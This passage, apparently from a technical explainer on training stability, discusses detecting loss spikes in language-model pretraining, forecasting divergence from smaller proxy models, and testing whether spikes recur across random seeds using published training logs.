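where MAD is the median distance of recent losses from their running median. The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation for normal noise. A spike begins when z exceeds 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps. A few extreme losses hardly move a median, so they don't hide the next spike. But the method counts a harmless one-step rise from 0.89 to 1.07 as one spike, the same as an excursion in which the loss reached 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. A warning that predicted both equally well would still not tell an operator which spikes needed a rollback.

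### Forecasts from smaller models

Operators can forecast some instabilities before a large run begins. In the work on small-scale proxies described earlier, Wortsman and colleagues trained models of several sizes without QK-Norm and recorded the largest attention logit in the first layer at step 2,000. Every model whose largest logit passed 10,000 diverged. For each learning rate, they fitted a curve of this logit against model size. The curve for a learning rate of 0.01 predicted that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would cross 10,000. When they trained that model at that rate, it diverged, with a largest logit close to the predicted value.

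This is a strong test because the prediction came before the run, but it doesn't show that the method can predict when a sudden spike will occur. The threshold of 10,000 may not apply to other models, since Moonshot AI began shrinking Kimi K2's weights when a logit passed 100.

The same approach revealed a problem the researchers weren't looking for. Gradients shrank as models grew, until their typical size approached AdamW's ε of 10⁻⁸ and the updates became too small. In a 4.8-billion-parameter model with a very high learning rate, lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ reduced the loss and prevented a collapse in the gradients, while raising it to 10⁻⁶ made training unstable. Small models were useful here because the researchers measured how a quantity changed with size, whereas Marin's 22B and 70B trials ran smoothly and only suggested that QK-Norm was unnecessary.

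### Whether a spike recurs with a new seed

If a spike recurs with different random seeds, operators can use repeated small runs to look for a fault in the recipe. *Loss Spikes with NoPE Positional Embedding*, a short note on Weights & Biases, describes a one-billion-parameter model trained without explicit information about token positions. The loss spiked and never recovered. A rerun with a new seed failed in about the same region, while two models with some positional information were much more stable. This suggests a structural fault, though the comparison includes only four runs.

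A larger set of logs could provide a better test. In 2026, honglu2875 released *rig training logs*, which contains complete logs from 342 small pretraining runs. One study of gradient spikes in this set has 12 runs of a 250-million-parameter model, with three seeds at each of four learning rates, all on the same arrangement of processors. The data description doesn't report whether the spikes recurred across seeds.

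Anyone can check, since the logs contain the loss and gradient norm at every step. If runs with all three seeds spiked at the highest learning rates and none spiked at the lowest, that would suggest the recipe causes the spikes. A spike with only one seed would be harder to interpret, because the seed sets both the starting parameters and the order of the text. Three seeds are also too few to rule out a problem with the recipe. If a recipe causes a spike in 30% of runs, there is about a one in three chance that none of the three runs will have one.

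The logs could also show how often a jump in the gradient norm leads to a loss spike. Researchers would need the full logs for this, because the accompanying charts keep at most 1,440 points from runs of about 9,500 steps and can omit a one-step jump. The update norms are available only at separate diagnostic steps. If those steps are more than eight apart, the logs could miss the kind of warning that came before most of the CLIP spikes.
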